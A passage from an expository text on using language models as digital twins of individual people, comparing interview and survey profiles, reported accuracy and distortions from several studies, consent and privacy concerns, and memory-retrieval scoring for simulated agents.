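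Claude Opus 5.5 made both the predictions and the judgments behind these shares, so the shares reflect its own judgment of what it can infer. An earlier check with GPT-4o tested the explanation more directly. When Park and colleagues removed the 30 survey questions whose answers were easiest to find in the transcripts, the interview agents still led the demographic agents by 0.095 in normalised accuracy. When they removed the 30 questions that were easiest to infer, the lead was still 0.080. Even on questions that the transcript neither answers nor clearly implies, the interview agents are about five points more accurate than the demographic agents. Park and colleagues do not yet know why.

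An interview's usefulness depends largely on having a model that can read the transcript. Park and colleagues also converted each interview into a list of 128 numbers representing its overall meaning and trained a standard statistical classifier on them. It got 61.6% of the survey answers right, no better than a classifier given the five demographic facts.

Some inferences are more personal than others. One participant described themselves as "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations", and the model used this to predict an opinion on the death penalty. It could have made the same kind of guess from a ticked box marked "liberal". The supervisor example depends on a fact about one person's life. Marian's answer about the high street requires the same kind of inference, so the model needs the fact about her mother and the ability to connect it to the question.

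### What interviews and surveys each predict

The tie between interviews and surveys conceals a clear division by subject. The table gives Cohen's κ between the agents' answers and the participants' answers for four groups of survey questions:

| Questions | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
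| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Descriptions of oneself, such as health, happiness and class (18) | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

Interviews are better for predicting facts about a person's life and how they see themselves, while surveys are better for predicting attitudes, especially on gender, sexuality and family, confidence in institutions, and civil liberties. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys do better on attitudes because attitude questions resemble one another. For example, someone who would let a communist give a public speech will often let an atheist give one too, but few people mention either view when telling their life story.

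Using both sources gave better results than using either one alone in every section of the survey, by 0.9 to 6.3 points. So the two sources contain partly different information about a person, and a builder who can use only one should choose based on the questions the agent will have to answer.

Survey answers have a practical advantage: many already exist. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) uses data from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch study whose members answer questionnaires year after year. It builds profiles from the answers that 6,276 members gave before 2023, without interviewing them again, and tests the agents against the members' later answers.

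### How much of the interview is necessary

Because a two-hour interview is a lot to ask of participants, Park and colleagues tested how much of the transcript the agents needed. They deleted a random 80% of each participant's questions and answers, equivalent to 96 minutes, and left the rest in order. Accuracy on the survey fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. The shortened transcript contained only about 1,300 words from the participant but kept about three quarters of the interview's accuracy advantage over demographics.

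This suggests that breadth matters more than detail. Park and colleagues suspect that once the model has information relevant to the question, further details change its prediction very little. The result doesn't quite show that a 24-minute interview would be enough. A random fifth of a long conversation still touches on many subjects, while a short interview would have to skip most of them or rush through them. Later answers in a long conversation may also be franker because the participant has been talking for an hour.

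They also had GPT-4o rewrite each transcript as bullet points, which kept the facts but not the participant's way of speaking. Agents given these summaries scored 68.7%, keeping 91% of the transcript agents' lead over agents based on demographics. How people express themselves therefore adds little when the task is to choose from a list of options. It matters much more when an agent has to write Marian's text to her sister, because a summary would lose the short messages without greetings that the agent needs to imitate.

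### When a model writes the profile

The evidence on summaries is mixed. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that, on Twin-2K-500, agents given a summary did worse than agents given the full record. Its explanation is that how the material is organised matters as well as how much there is. The paper tests a profile in three parts: the person's background and knowledge, how they approach choices, and what they prefer and prioritise. Marian's background would include her job and her mother. The second part would include her habit of starting with whatever she feels guilty about, and the third would record that she cares more about her mother's access to the shops than about quiet streets.

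Some builders keep both the summary and the original. The full profiles in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) begin each section with a summary, followed by the participant's own words and her answers to fixed questions. The prompt tells the model to treat this record as "behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". This instruction addresses the risk that a model given someone's exact words might repeat an old remark where the person would have said something new.

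The more serious danger is that the model will make the person seem more consistent than they are. Suppose it reads that Marian is a nurse who votes Labour and cycles, and writes that she "cares deeply about the environment and public health". That fits the facts, but Marian never said it. An agent with this profile will confidently and consistently favour closing the high street, but the consistency will have come from the model. For this reason, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) avoids model-written text entirely. Each of its profiles lists 31 attributes of a real respondent to a European survey: country, nine facts about the person's situation, and 21 answers about personal values. The profile shortens the questions but keeps the answers as the respondent gave them.

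A model can also write a profile with no data about anyone, but this works poorly even for groups. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet invent varied characters for each demographic group and then answer survey questions as them. They measured the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. On the General Social Survey, the invented characters scored 0.160. Telling the model only one fact, such as "You are Male", gave a better score, 0.151.

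### Records of behaviour

Records of behaviour are an attractive alternative to interviews, because people often do something different from what they tell an interviewer. Firms have large amounts of such data, and nobody has to fill in a form. Lee and colleagues tested two kinds, film reviews and online shopping histories. For each reviewer or shopper, a model wrote a description and guessed attributes such as age, political party and religion. The researchers then chose the 30 descriptions that best fitted a demographic group and had the model use them to predict the group's survey answers.

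The film reviews and shopping histories hardly helped. On the General Social Survey, agents with film reviews were at 0.169, the same as agents that received only the question. Those with shopping histories were at 0.163, still worse than agents given the single demographic fact. This was mainly because the model often assigned people to the wrong group. When Lee and colleagues assigned the reviewers and shoppers using their real demographics, the match improved substantially. Profiles built from answers to other questions in the same survey generalised best, and they improved with more answers.

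This result provides little evidence about whether Marian's own shopping would help to predict her opinions, because the reviewers and shoppers were not the people who answered the surveys. Lee and colleagues state that they were not trying to replicate individuals. A person's film reviews might help a lot in predicting which film she will watch next but hardly at all in predicting her views on school prayer.

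The most promising record of an individual may be broader than an interview. Park and colleagues cite Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), who found that a model given a record of someone's everyday computer use, collected with consent, could accurately predict that person's later behaviour. Park and colleagues propose combining such records with interviews, because an interview captures how people understand themselves but may miss how they act when money or reputation is at stake. They haven't yet tested the combination.

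### Choosing attributes for each question

The profiles described so far stay the same whatever the question. An alternative is to select the few facts relevant to each question, which can matter because irrelevant details sometimes do harm. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments by Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) in which details such as a favourite colour lowered a model's performance on factual tasks by up to 30 percentage points.

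Fröhling and colleagues compared six ways of choosing five attributes for each question. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six open models of the Llama and Qwen families. For each survey they chose 20 questions, half of them questions on which people largely agree and half on which they differ widely. The six methods were:

- the five survey answers that correlate most strongly with the answer to the target question;
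- the five that a standard machine-learning classifier relies on most when it predicts that answer;
- the five questions whose wording is most similar to the target question;
- the five questions on which people differ most, whatever the target;
- five that a language model selects from the full list of questions;
- the five to which a language model gives the highest scores when it rates each question separately from 0 to 100.

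Plain correlation worked best, and both correlation and the classifier beat the language models' own choices, even though the models' training on a great deal of social science might have helped them pick the facts they can use. The models' choices also varied between runs. The largest Llama model put the same attribute first in only about 58% of repeated runs, and the ratings from 0 to 100 varied even more.

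Extra facts about a person were most useful on contested questions. With these attributes in the prompt, the models predicted answers better where people disagreed than where they largely agreed, and without them the reverse was true. A model's default answer tends to be the majority's, which is a good guess when nearly everyone agrees, so personal details may then only make the prediction worse.

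These results have two limits for individual simulation. Fröhling and colleagues scored only the overall distribution of answers, not the predictions for each person. The correlation method needs other people's answers to the target question or a very similar one, which is a problem for questions that nobody has asked before, but not for filling gaps in an old survey.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, did test individuals. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The researchers wanted to predict these choices from a small part of each person's record. Their procedure has three steps:

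1. A language model reads the questions and proposes traits that might affect the choices. It proposed six.
2. For each trait, the model finds the person's relevant answers elsewhere in the survey. The procedure then makes predictions with and without this evidence for 20 people and 20 products, and keeps a trait only if it improves accuracy. Two traits survived: restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands.
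3. The procedure writes a rule for when each trait counts. For example, a taste for unusual brands should affect the prediction only if the product is clearly mainstream or clearly distinctive.

The final profile used seven of the person's answers. Deng and colleagues tested it on 30 other people and the 20 remaining products. A small OpenAI model predicted 57.3% of the choices correctly with the full survey record and 62.3% with the seven answers and the rule. Participants had also answered the same questions in a later round, and the model's accuracy on those answers rose from 55.8% to 62.6%. Larger models with the full record did not reliably beat the small model with the short profile.

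This is a real gain on people and products the procedure had never seen, but it starts from a low base. Random guessing gets half of these yes-or-no choices right, and the participants repeated their own choices 85% of the time. The test had only 30 people and one task. The procedure learned which facts matter from 20 other people's answers to the same kind of question, so it would have to learn them again for a different kind.

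Both methods can only choose among recorded facts. If the data consist of a questionnaire, no selection method will find Marian's Fridays at the chemist. Selection is most useful when the data come from a broad interview or a long record, which is likely to contain the decisive fact.

### Cost, consent and privacy

The main expense in building a good profile is paying the person. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, $30 for the second round, and up to $10 more per round depending on the games. Participants' answers in the second round cost about 12 cents each. Running an interview agent through all 244 questions cost $0.72 at list prices, or about 0.3 cents per answer.

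At these prices, an interview agent has to answer about 530 questions to recover the $60 its profile cost. The true number is lower because the $60 also paid for the first round of surveys. Even so, asking the person directly is cheaper if the researcher has only a few dozen questions. Park and colleagues recommend rich profiles when researchers will use the agents for many purposes and the interview covers the right subjects. They don't think it's worth interviewing people about fashion and then asking their agents about exercise.

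The details that make a profile accurate also make the person easy to recognise. Park and colleagues automatically replaced participants' names with pseudonyms, but a life story identifies someone in many other ways. In one published excerpt, they also blanked out the hometown, age, degree and jobs. The remaining text still described in detail a childhood, an illness, a favourite album and a career that returned to its starting point, and a friend might well recognise the person from it.

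The researchers therefore put much of their effort into consent, working on it with their university's ethics board for more than six months. Participants learned that researchers would use their data to build models that "aim to simulate how [they] might behave", that complete anonymity would be hard to achieve, and that future models might infer more from the same interview than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, even after finishing the study, and the researchers have promised to honour deletion requests for 25 years. The researchers also promised to tell participants about important changes in what the models can do and to reassess the risks when that happens.

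This last promise addresses a problem that one-time consent can't solve. A participant who agreed in 2024 had in mind, at most, what GPT-4o could do with her transcript. Two years later, the same transcript produced a more accurate agent.

One person's consent also doesn't cover everyone described in the profile. The interviewer asks about arrests of family members, the health of loved ones and a partner's work. If Marian gave such an interview, her agent's profile would include her mother's difficulty walking and her son's unreliable promises, without either of them having agreed to it.

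The terms of consent allow only academic use. As of November 2026, Park and colleagues had not publicly released the interviews or the agents made from them. Other researchers can apply for the participants' answers to the fixed questionnaires, with names removed. Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. Stanford University holds the data, and the researchers say that nobody will use the interviews or the agents commercially.

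## Does a fuller profile help with new kinds of questions?

The interview agents succeed partly because their profiles overlap with their test. The interview covers family, work, health and politics, and so do many questions in the General Social Survey. But a person who lets an agent answer for her will eventually want it to answer questions unlike anything in the profile, such as whether she would apply for a job if an algorithm sorted the applications. Peng and colleagues asked many such questions in the 19 studies that make up their "mega-study".

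### The mega-study

The participants came from *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions each over four rounds. The four rounds together took a participant 145 minutes on average. Each record holds 279 answers from personality tests, 85 from tests of cognitive ability, 48 from classic experiments on errors of judgement, 40 decisions about whether to buy a product, 34 answers on economic preferences and 14 demographic facts. Marian's record would include how anxious she is and how she does on a reasoning test, but not that her mother walks with a frame.

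Toubia and colleagues withheld some of the participants' answers and had digital twins predict them. The twins' accuracy was nearly 90% of the participants' own consistency. Peng and colleagues, who include four of the dataset's six creators, thought this test was too narrow because it relied on famous tasks that may appear in a model's training data and did not compare the twins with agents given only demographic facts.

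The team invited the same people back for new studies, and 1,784 took part in at least one. Many took part in several, for a total of 13,506 participations. Social scientists proposed studies in their own fields, on subjects such as creativity, privacy, luxury goods, misinformation and hiring. Some studies repeated a published design and others used new material. The team registered 164 outcomes before collecting the data, so it could not select outcomes afterwards by how good or bad the results looked.

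For each participant, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the entire record, about 128,000 characters, and the questions the participant had answered. They repeated this with only the 14 demographic facts, and again with no information about the person.

| What the model received | Scaled accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
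| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record instead of an empty profile brings the average prediction less than a tenth of a point closer to the person's answer on a seven-point scale. The difference in accuracy between the full record and the demographic facts is so small that it could easily be chance.

The correlations are more encouraging. They were positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, and clearly higher with the full record than with the demographic facts. The twins therefore carry some information about which people will give higher answers than others. But a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

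The twins' averages were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers calculated that a company could estimate the average answer about as well by asking ten real people.

Peng and colleagues tested whether a different set-up would have done better, trying GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which makes the model give its most likely answer each time. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record, which is ten times as long.

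Later models have not done much better. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested several, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on 17 held-out tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

### How the twins differ from their people

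Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. One, hyper-rationality, concerns how an agent reasons, with the twins choosing more like textbook rational actors than people do. The other four are directly relevant to what a fuller profile achieves.

The researchers call the first *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. To find out why, they put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the distances between them. On average, a twin with the full record was 0.252 away from its own person, but only 0.175 away from the answer the same model gave with an empty profile. Suppose the generic model answers 5 out of 7 to the question about the job and the algorithm, and Marian answers 2. A typical twin would answer 4, so her record moves the answer in the right direction but leaves it closer to the generic answer than to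 hers.

*Stereotyping* concerns what the twins' answers move toward when they move. Full-record twins were just 0.132 away from twins that had only the demographic facts. So even with hundreds of answers about Marian's personality and reasoning, her twin would stay close to a twin of any divorced, Labour-voting nurse of her age.

*Answering the persona, not the person* examines this pattern with 14,000 agents built from participants in the European Social Survey. Each profile included demographic facts and personal values, and the agents answered 15 attitude questions. The profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in the human answers. They produced 2.4 times as much variation in the agents' answers with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash. People with the same profile still disagree for reasons the profile does not contain, and the agents leave out most of that disagreement.

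The agents' answers correlated 0.55 to 0.59 with the typical answer for people with the same profile, but only 0.26 to 0.28 with the actual person's answer. Running the model again does not recover the person's own answers, because the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained. The agents also relied on a few facts at a time, usually those closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential fact, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

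*Representation bias* means that the twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. In the mega-study they did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Part of this difference may come from how the groups answer rather than how well the twins model them. Moderates tend to choose answers near the middle of a scale, and twins whose answers vary too little also end up there. Some groups may also answer less consistently than others, but nobody could check this here because the participants answered each question only once.

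The last of the four is *ideological bias*, a lean in the twins' answers. The twins were more likely than the people they simulate to answer that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's health care. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, found targeted advertising less intrusive and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. A firm that tested a recruitment algorithm on twins would overestimate how readily applicants would accept it. Peng and colleagues don't know whether the lean comes from the training data, later training on human feedback or the developer's standing instructions.

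### Most of what the twins miss is stable

Noise in people's own answers is not the main reason for the twins' weak results. Ahn and colleagues found that 61.2% of the variance in deviations from the item mean in Twin-2K-500 is stable. Of this, 54.8 points reflect how a person answers particular items (person-by-item signal), and only 6.4 reflect the person's general tendency across items (person signal).

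A participant's own answer from about four weeks earlier recovers 58% of the person-by-item signal. The model, which had the person's record but not that answer, recovers about 10%. It recovers more of the person signal (32%, compared with 88% for the earlier answers), but that signal is too small to help much.

Ahn and colleagues also looked at three other datasets. The first is the mega-study. The second is a set of four attitude questions from the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), which GPT-3 answered in place of the respondents. The third, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social-science experiments, and the model tested on it had been fine-tuned on 170 of them. The table shows the agents' accuracy, the accuracy of predicting the item mean for everyone, and the agents' de-meaned R², which gives no credit for knowing the average.

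| Dataset | Agents' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Agents' de-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

Accuracy is defined differently across rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row. The item mean is more accurate than the agent in every row, so if accuracy is the aim, anyone who already has other people's answers to a question would do better to use the average of those answers.

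The mega-study also found that each addition to the profile improved the predictions. With the temperature at zero, the de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty profile, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. The full record doubled the result from demographic facts but still missed about nine tenths of the person-by-item signal.

### Missing information or unused information?

The twins could fall short because the record lacks relevant information, or because the model doesn't use the information there. A builder should collect different material in the first case and process the same material differently in the second.

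Ahn and colleagues' comparison with a ridge regression shows that the model leaves some information unused. Ridge regression keeps the weights on its many inputs small to reduce the risk of fitting coincidences. The regression's de-meaned R² was 9.00% in the mega-study, against 4.44% for the twins, and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, against 5.28%.

Even with other participants' answers, the regression captured only about a quarter of the 61.2% that is stable in Twin-2K-500. A better method might find more in the same records, but 500 answers about personality and reasoning may have little to do with many of the questions.

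How much the model recovers also depends heavily on the question. On the ten questions in Twin-2K-500 that ask whether the participant supports a particular policy, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 available points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions from tasks unrelated to policy, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. The model was the same, and people's answers in the two sets are about equally stable and personal. The likely reason for the gap is that every record includes party and political ideology, which help predict views on policies but very little about the rest. Ahn and colleagues are more cautious, and write that this comparison can't show whether the records lack the needed information or the model fails to use it.

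A smaller experiment varied the subject of the profile while keeping the person the same. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about health care, surveillance cameras or housing density. In a separate questionnaire, the participants reported what they would think if circumstances changed, for example if camera footage were available for only two days and officials looked at it only after an incident. A model then predicted these answers, and a prediction counted as correct if it came within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale.

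GPT-4o got 63.11% right when it had the person's interview on the same subject, and 44.64% when it had their interview on a different subject. With no interview, it got 39.83%, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 in *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026). An interview on a different subject therefore gave only about a fifth of the improvement that one on the same subject did. The few participants who answered twice gave the same answers 85.66% of the time.

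Giving the model more interview material on the relevant subject did not help much either. When Li and colleagues varied how much of the interview it received, its accuracy on questions about changed circumstances stayed within one point. The model's main difficulty was judging whether a person would change her mind. On health care, 虎嗅网 reports, GPT-4o judged this correctly only 49.36% of the time, though when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 88.89% of the time. Interviews show what people think and why, but they seldom show how much it would take to change their minds.

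Two further results fit this account. Zhang and Ma found that a subset of a person's answers, chosen for its relevance to personality, predicted personality items nearly as well as the full record. Deng and colleagues predicted purchases better from seven relevant answers and a rule for using them than from the full record, so the model had not been using those seven answers well when it had the full record.

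Both explanations are therefore partly right, but for different questions. When the profile touches on the subject, the model often misses the relevant facts or gives them the wrong weight, so selecting the relevant facts for it helps. When the profile has nothing on the subject, no instruction can make up for the missing information. For example, Marian's record would hold 279 answers about her personality, but none would show why she wants cars on the high street.

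### The reply from the interview study

In their November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues ran their own agents through several of the mega-study's tests. For 200 participants, they compared each agent's survey answers with the person's answers and with those of a generic simulation that knew nothing about the person. Agents given only five demographic facts agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with their own person 61% of the time, the same failure that Peng and colleagues had found.

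When agents had both the interview and survey answers, the order reversed, and they agreed with their person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. They also agreed with their person more often than with the demographic prediction, by 3.6 percentage points. When the participants themselves were asked again two weeks later, they gave the same answers 80% of the time.

Park and colleagues then measured eight distortions that earlier researchers had reported. For each one, they calculated how far the combined profile moved the agents from the demographic result towards the human value.

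| Distortion | Demographic profile | Interview and survey answers | Participants | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between distributions, in answer options | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
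| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Correlation of attitudes with political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in the economic games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median is 53.5%. Interviews alone closed a median of 42% of the gaps, and survey answers alone closed 40%. None of the eight distortions disappeared.

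The three rows on correlations and dimensions describe opinions that are too closely linked. Among real people, opposing gun control only weakly predicts someone's view on abortion. Among demographic agents it predicts that view far too strongly, because one underlying scale, roughly left to right, drives most of their answers.

The row on experimental effects comes from five published experiments that both the participants and the agents completed. Agents with demographic profiles exaggerated the treatment effect by a median factor of 8.2, and agents with the combined profile still exaggerated it almost fivefold. A researcher who used these agents to plan a study would recruit too few participants to detect the real effect. The agents ranked the five experiments well by effect size, with a correlation of 0.92 for the combined profile, though five is a small number.

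The table is weaker evidence about individuals than it looks. Shuffling the agents among the participants would leave the first five rows unchanged, and random errors can even improve the results in some of those rows. Agents built from the self-written paragraph had the weakest correlations between questions and were the least accurate about individuals. Stronger evidence comes from the comparison of 73% with 64% and from the combined agents' 13.5-point lead over the most common answer.

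Park and colleagues also tested for bias. The accuracy gap between the best-predicted and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with the combined profile, and the gap between income groups fell from 3.7 to 2.6. The participants' own consistency differed by 3.5 and 3.9 points across the same education and income groups, respectively, so some of the apparent representation bias may reflect how consistently people answer. For religious attendance, the accuracy gap grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The agents had almost no partisan lean on 92 questions related to ideology, but this left-right test would not detect the lean towards trust in people and in technology that Peng and colleagues found.

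### Why the studies differ

The most important difference is how close the test questions were to the profile. Park and colleagues screened out direct overlaps, but the agents given survey answers still saw the person's other answers from the same survey, including those on related subjects. In the 2024 version, these agents did much worse without the related answers. In the mega-study, the profile contained personality and reasoning tests, while the questions were about hiring software, news stories and luxury brands.

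In Park and colleagues' economic games, as in the mega-study, a fuller profile didn't improve predictions. Nothing in the interview or the survey resembles dividing $5 with a stranger, and the average error on this one unfamiliar task was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the combined profile. Predicting the sample average for everyone gives an error of 0.28.

However, a shared subject is a poor guide to how close two questions are. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse than usual on political outcomes, while the model in Ahn and colleagues' analysis did best on support for policies. Some of the mega-study's political questions were unusual, such as what participants thought of people who donate to both parties. Someone's ideology is a much better clue to her view on a tax than to her view of such donors. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* also found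 agents more reliable on politics and values, family, and religion than on lived experience. The General Social Survey has many questions on the first three subjects.

Interviews may be better material than questionnaires for some purposes, but the format can't explain the whole difference, because in the interview study, agents given only survey answers did as well on the General Social Survey as agents given only interviews. It may matter more that both sources covered the participants' lives and opinions. Peng and colleagues did not interview their participants, so their data can't show whether life stories would have helped with the 19 studies.

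The two teams also used different demographic profiles. Peng and colleagues included 14 facts, among them religion, religious attendance, income, marital status and employment, while Park and colleagues included five in their interview study. Several of the extra facts would directly or almost directly answer survey questions, so the fuller profile may look more valuable in the interview study than it would next to a longer demographic list.

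The early headline results seemed to contradict each other because they used different measures. The 85% reported in 2024 was a normalised accuracy, which an agent can raise by predicting something near the average. The 0.20 from the mega-study was a correlation across people, which an agent can't raise that way. But the choice of measure doesn't explain everything, because the combined agents of 2026 also do well on Cohen's κ, where making the same prediction for everyone scores zero.

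The base model seems to matter least. Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-4.1, but the profiles ranked the same with the older GPT-4o, which scored only about four points lower. In the mega-study, Ahn and colleagues calculated a de-meaned R² of 2.19% to 3.44% for GPT-5, DeepSeek and the Gemini models, all below GPT-4.1's. A model as strong as Claude Opus 5.5 might still do better on the 19 studies, but Peng and colleagues' published comparisons do not include it.

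### What is settled and what is not

Neither team now disputes that a handful of demographic facts is a poor basis for simulating one person, or that a fuller profile helps an agent tell people apart. Both also find that agents with the fullest profile still vary less than the people they simulate. Peng and colleagues found that such agents stay closer to the generic model than to the person, while Park and colleagues found the reverse for the combined profile. In two further evaluations, Wang and colleagues found that the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. The gain over the most common answer is large on questions near the subject of the profile, but no set-up in these studies has shown a gain of that size on new experiments and games.

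The teams still disagree about what to conclude from this. Peng and colleagues warn against using twins until someone corrects the distortions. Park and colleagues see rich self-reports as a way to correct them, but add that their findings do not show that simulated answers can or should replace human ones. It is unclear how much of the remaining person-by-item signal a better profile could supply. Some of it may depend on facts that no general interview would turn up, such as who needs a lift to the chemist on a Friday.

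An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would give people who have already done a long interview new studies like the 19 in the mega-study, and ask every question twice. They would then compare the interview agents with the item mean and with a long demographic profile, using a score that counts only deviations from the average. The interview study has interviews and repeated answers, and the mega-study has new questions, but neither has all three.

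## How should the agent remember?

If an agent only fills in questionnaires, all its information about a person can fit in one prompt. That isn't possible for an agent that stands in for Marian throughout March, because new things keep happening to her, such as making a promise, her knee getting worse, or her son cancelling. This agent needs two memory stores, which fail in different ways.

One memory store records the person's life up to the day the simulation starts. The builder fills it from interviews, messages or surveys, and everything in it should be true of the target person. The other is a log in which the harness records what the agent perceives, says and decides during the simulation. If the agent simulating Marian decides to leave her mother's gate for another week, the log contains an event that may never have happened to the real Marian.

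A system can work with just one of these. Park and colleagues gave their interview agents a rich life record and hardly any log. They needed a log only for the published experiments, where a choice can depend on what the participant has just read or done. For these, they added the earlier material and the agent's earlier choices to the end of the prompt as plain text. In the surveys, a prompt holds up to four questions and nothing about how the agent answered the others, so one wrong answer can't mislead the agent on the next forty questions.

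### The memory stream of 2023

The best-known design has the opposite balance. *Generative Agents* (2023), a project Joon Sung Park led before the interview study, describes a village of invented characters in a kind of video game, with GPT-3.5 playing all of them. Each character starts with one paragraph. John Lin, who keeps a pharmacy, has a paragraph of ten short statements, for example that he loves his family and knows his neighbour Yuriko well. The harness stores each statement as a separate memory. These make up his whole life record, and everything else he remembers comes from the game.

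Those memories go into a *memory stream*, a chronological list of entries. Each entry holds a sentence in ordinary English and the times when the harness created and last retrieved the entry. Most entries are observations of what the character or someone nearby is doing, or of objects, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

The stream grew too long for GPT-3.5's context window, and irrelevant entries distracted the model. Summarising the stream didn't solve this. When the researchers asked Isabella, who works at a café, what she was passionate about, a summary of all her experiences led to a bland answer about collaborations and cleanliness. When the model was given a few well-chosen memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as her Valentine's Day party.

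To choose memories, the harness gives every entry a score made of three parts:

- Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the harness stores the entry, and the prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10.
- Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the entry and the current situation. A model turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The harness then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|), which is close to 1 for texts about the same thing.

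The three parts have different ranges, so the harness rescales each one across all entries, giving the lowest value 0 and the highest 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

score = scaled recency + scaled importance + scaled relevance

The formula also allows a weight for each part, but *Generative Agents* set all three weights to 1. The highest-scoring entries go into the prompt until the context window is full.

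### Which of three memories reaches Marian's agent

On Thursday evening, Marian's sister asks what Marian is doing on Saturday. Suppose the memory store has only three entries, with invented but plausible ratings. The table shows each raw value, followed by an arrow and the scaled value.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate toast before work | 10 | 0.951 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |
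| Told a colleague that her knee was bad again | 48 | 0.786 → 0.82 | 4 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.50 | 2.32 |
| Promised her mother to mend the gate | 720 | 0.027 → 0 | 3 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 1 | 1.67 |

If the prompt had room for only one memory, the agent would plan around the knee and leave out the gate, because the gate's importance is rated 3. A general model might well give that rating, since mending a gate sounds like a chore, and GPT-3.5 rated "cleaning up the room" at 2 and asking a crush out at 8. But Marian has felt guilty about the gate for a month and might rate it 8 herself. With that rating, the gate would score 2.00, the knee would drop to 1.75, and the agent would plan Saturday correctly.

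A standard rating of a memory's importance reflects what matters to people in general, which is good enough for an invented character. To simulate a particular person, the builder would do better to include her profile in the rating prompt, or to count how often she returns to a subject unprompted.

A recency factor of 0.995 per hour halves an entry's recency score in just under six days, which suits a game that covers a few days. But in a record of 54 years, Marian's wedding and a holiday five years ago would both score practically zero, so recency wouldn't distinguish them. Each retrieval also resets the clock, which makes an entry that the harness has just used more likely to come up again. People's memories work somewhat like this too, but here the parts of Marian's real life that stay fresh depend on what the simulation has retrieved.

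According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use this score. In *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026), agents who host and attend events choose their memories by a weighted score that builds on the same kind of importance rating. *UXAgent* (2025), which simulates people trying out a website, multiplies the score by a weight for the type of memory. It favours recent entries in quick steps, such as deciding where to click, and relevant ones in slow steps, such as reflection. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates how people travel through a city, also matches entries by keyword and by place and time. This could be useful for Marian, because a question about a Friday on the high street would then bring up the trips to the chemist, even if it never mentioned her mother.

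### Reflection

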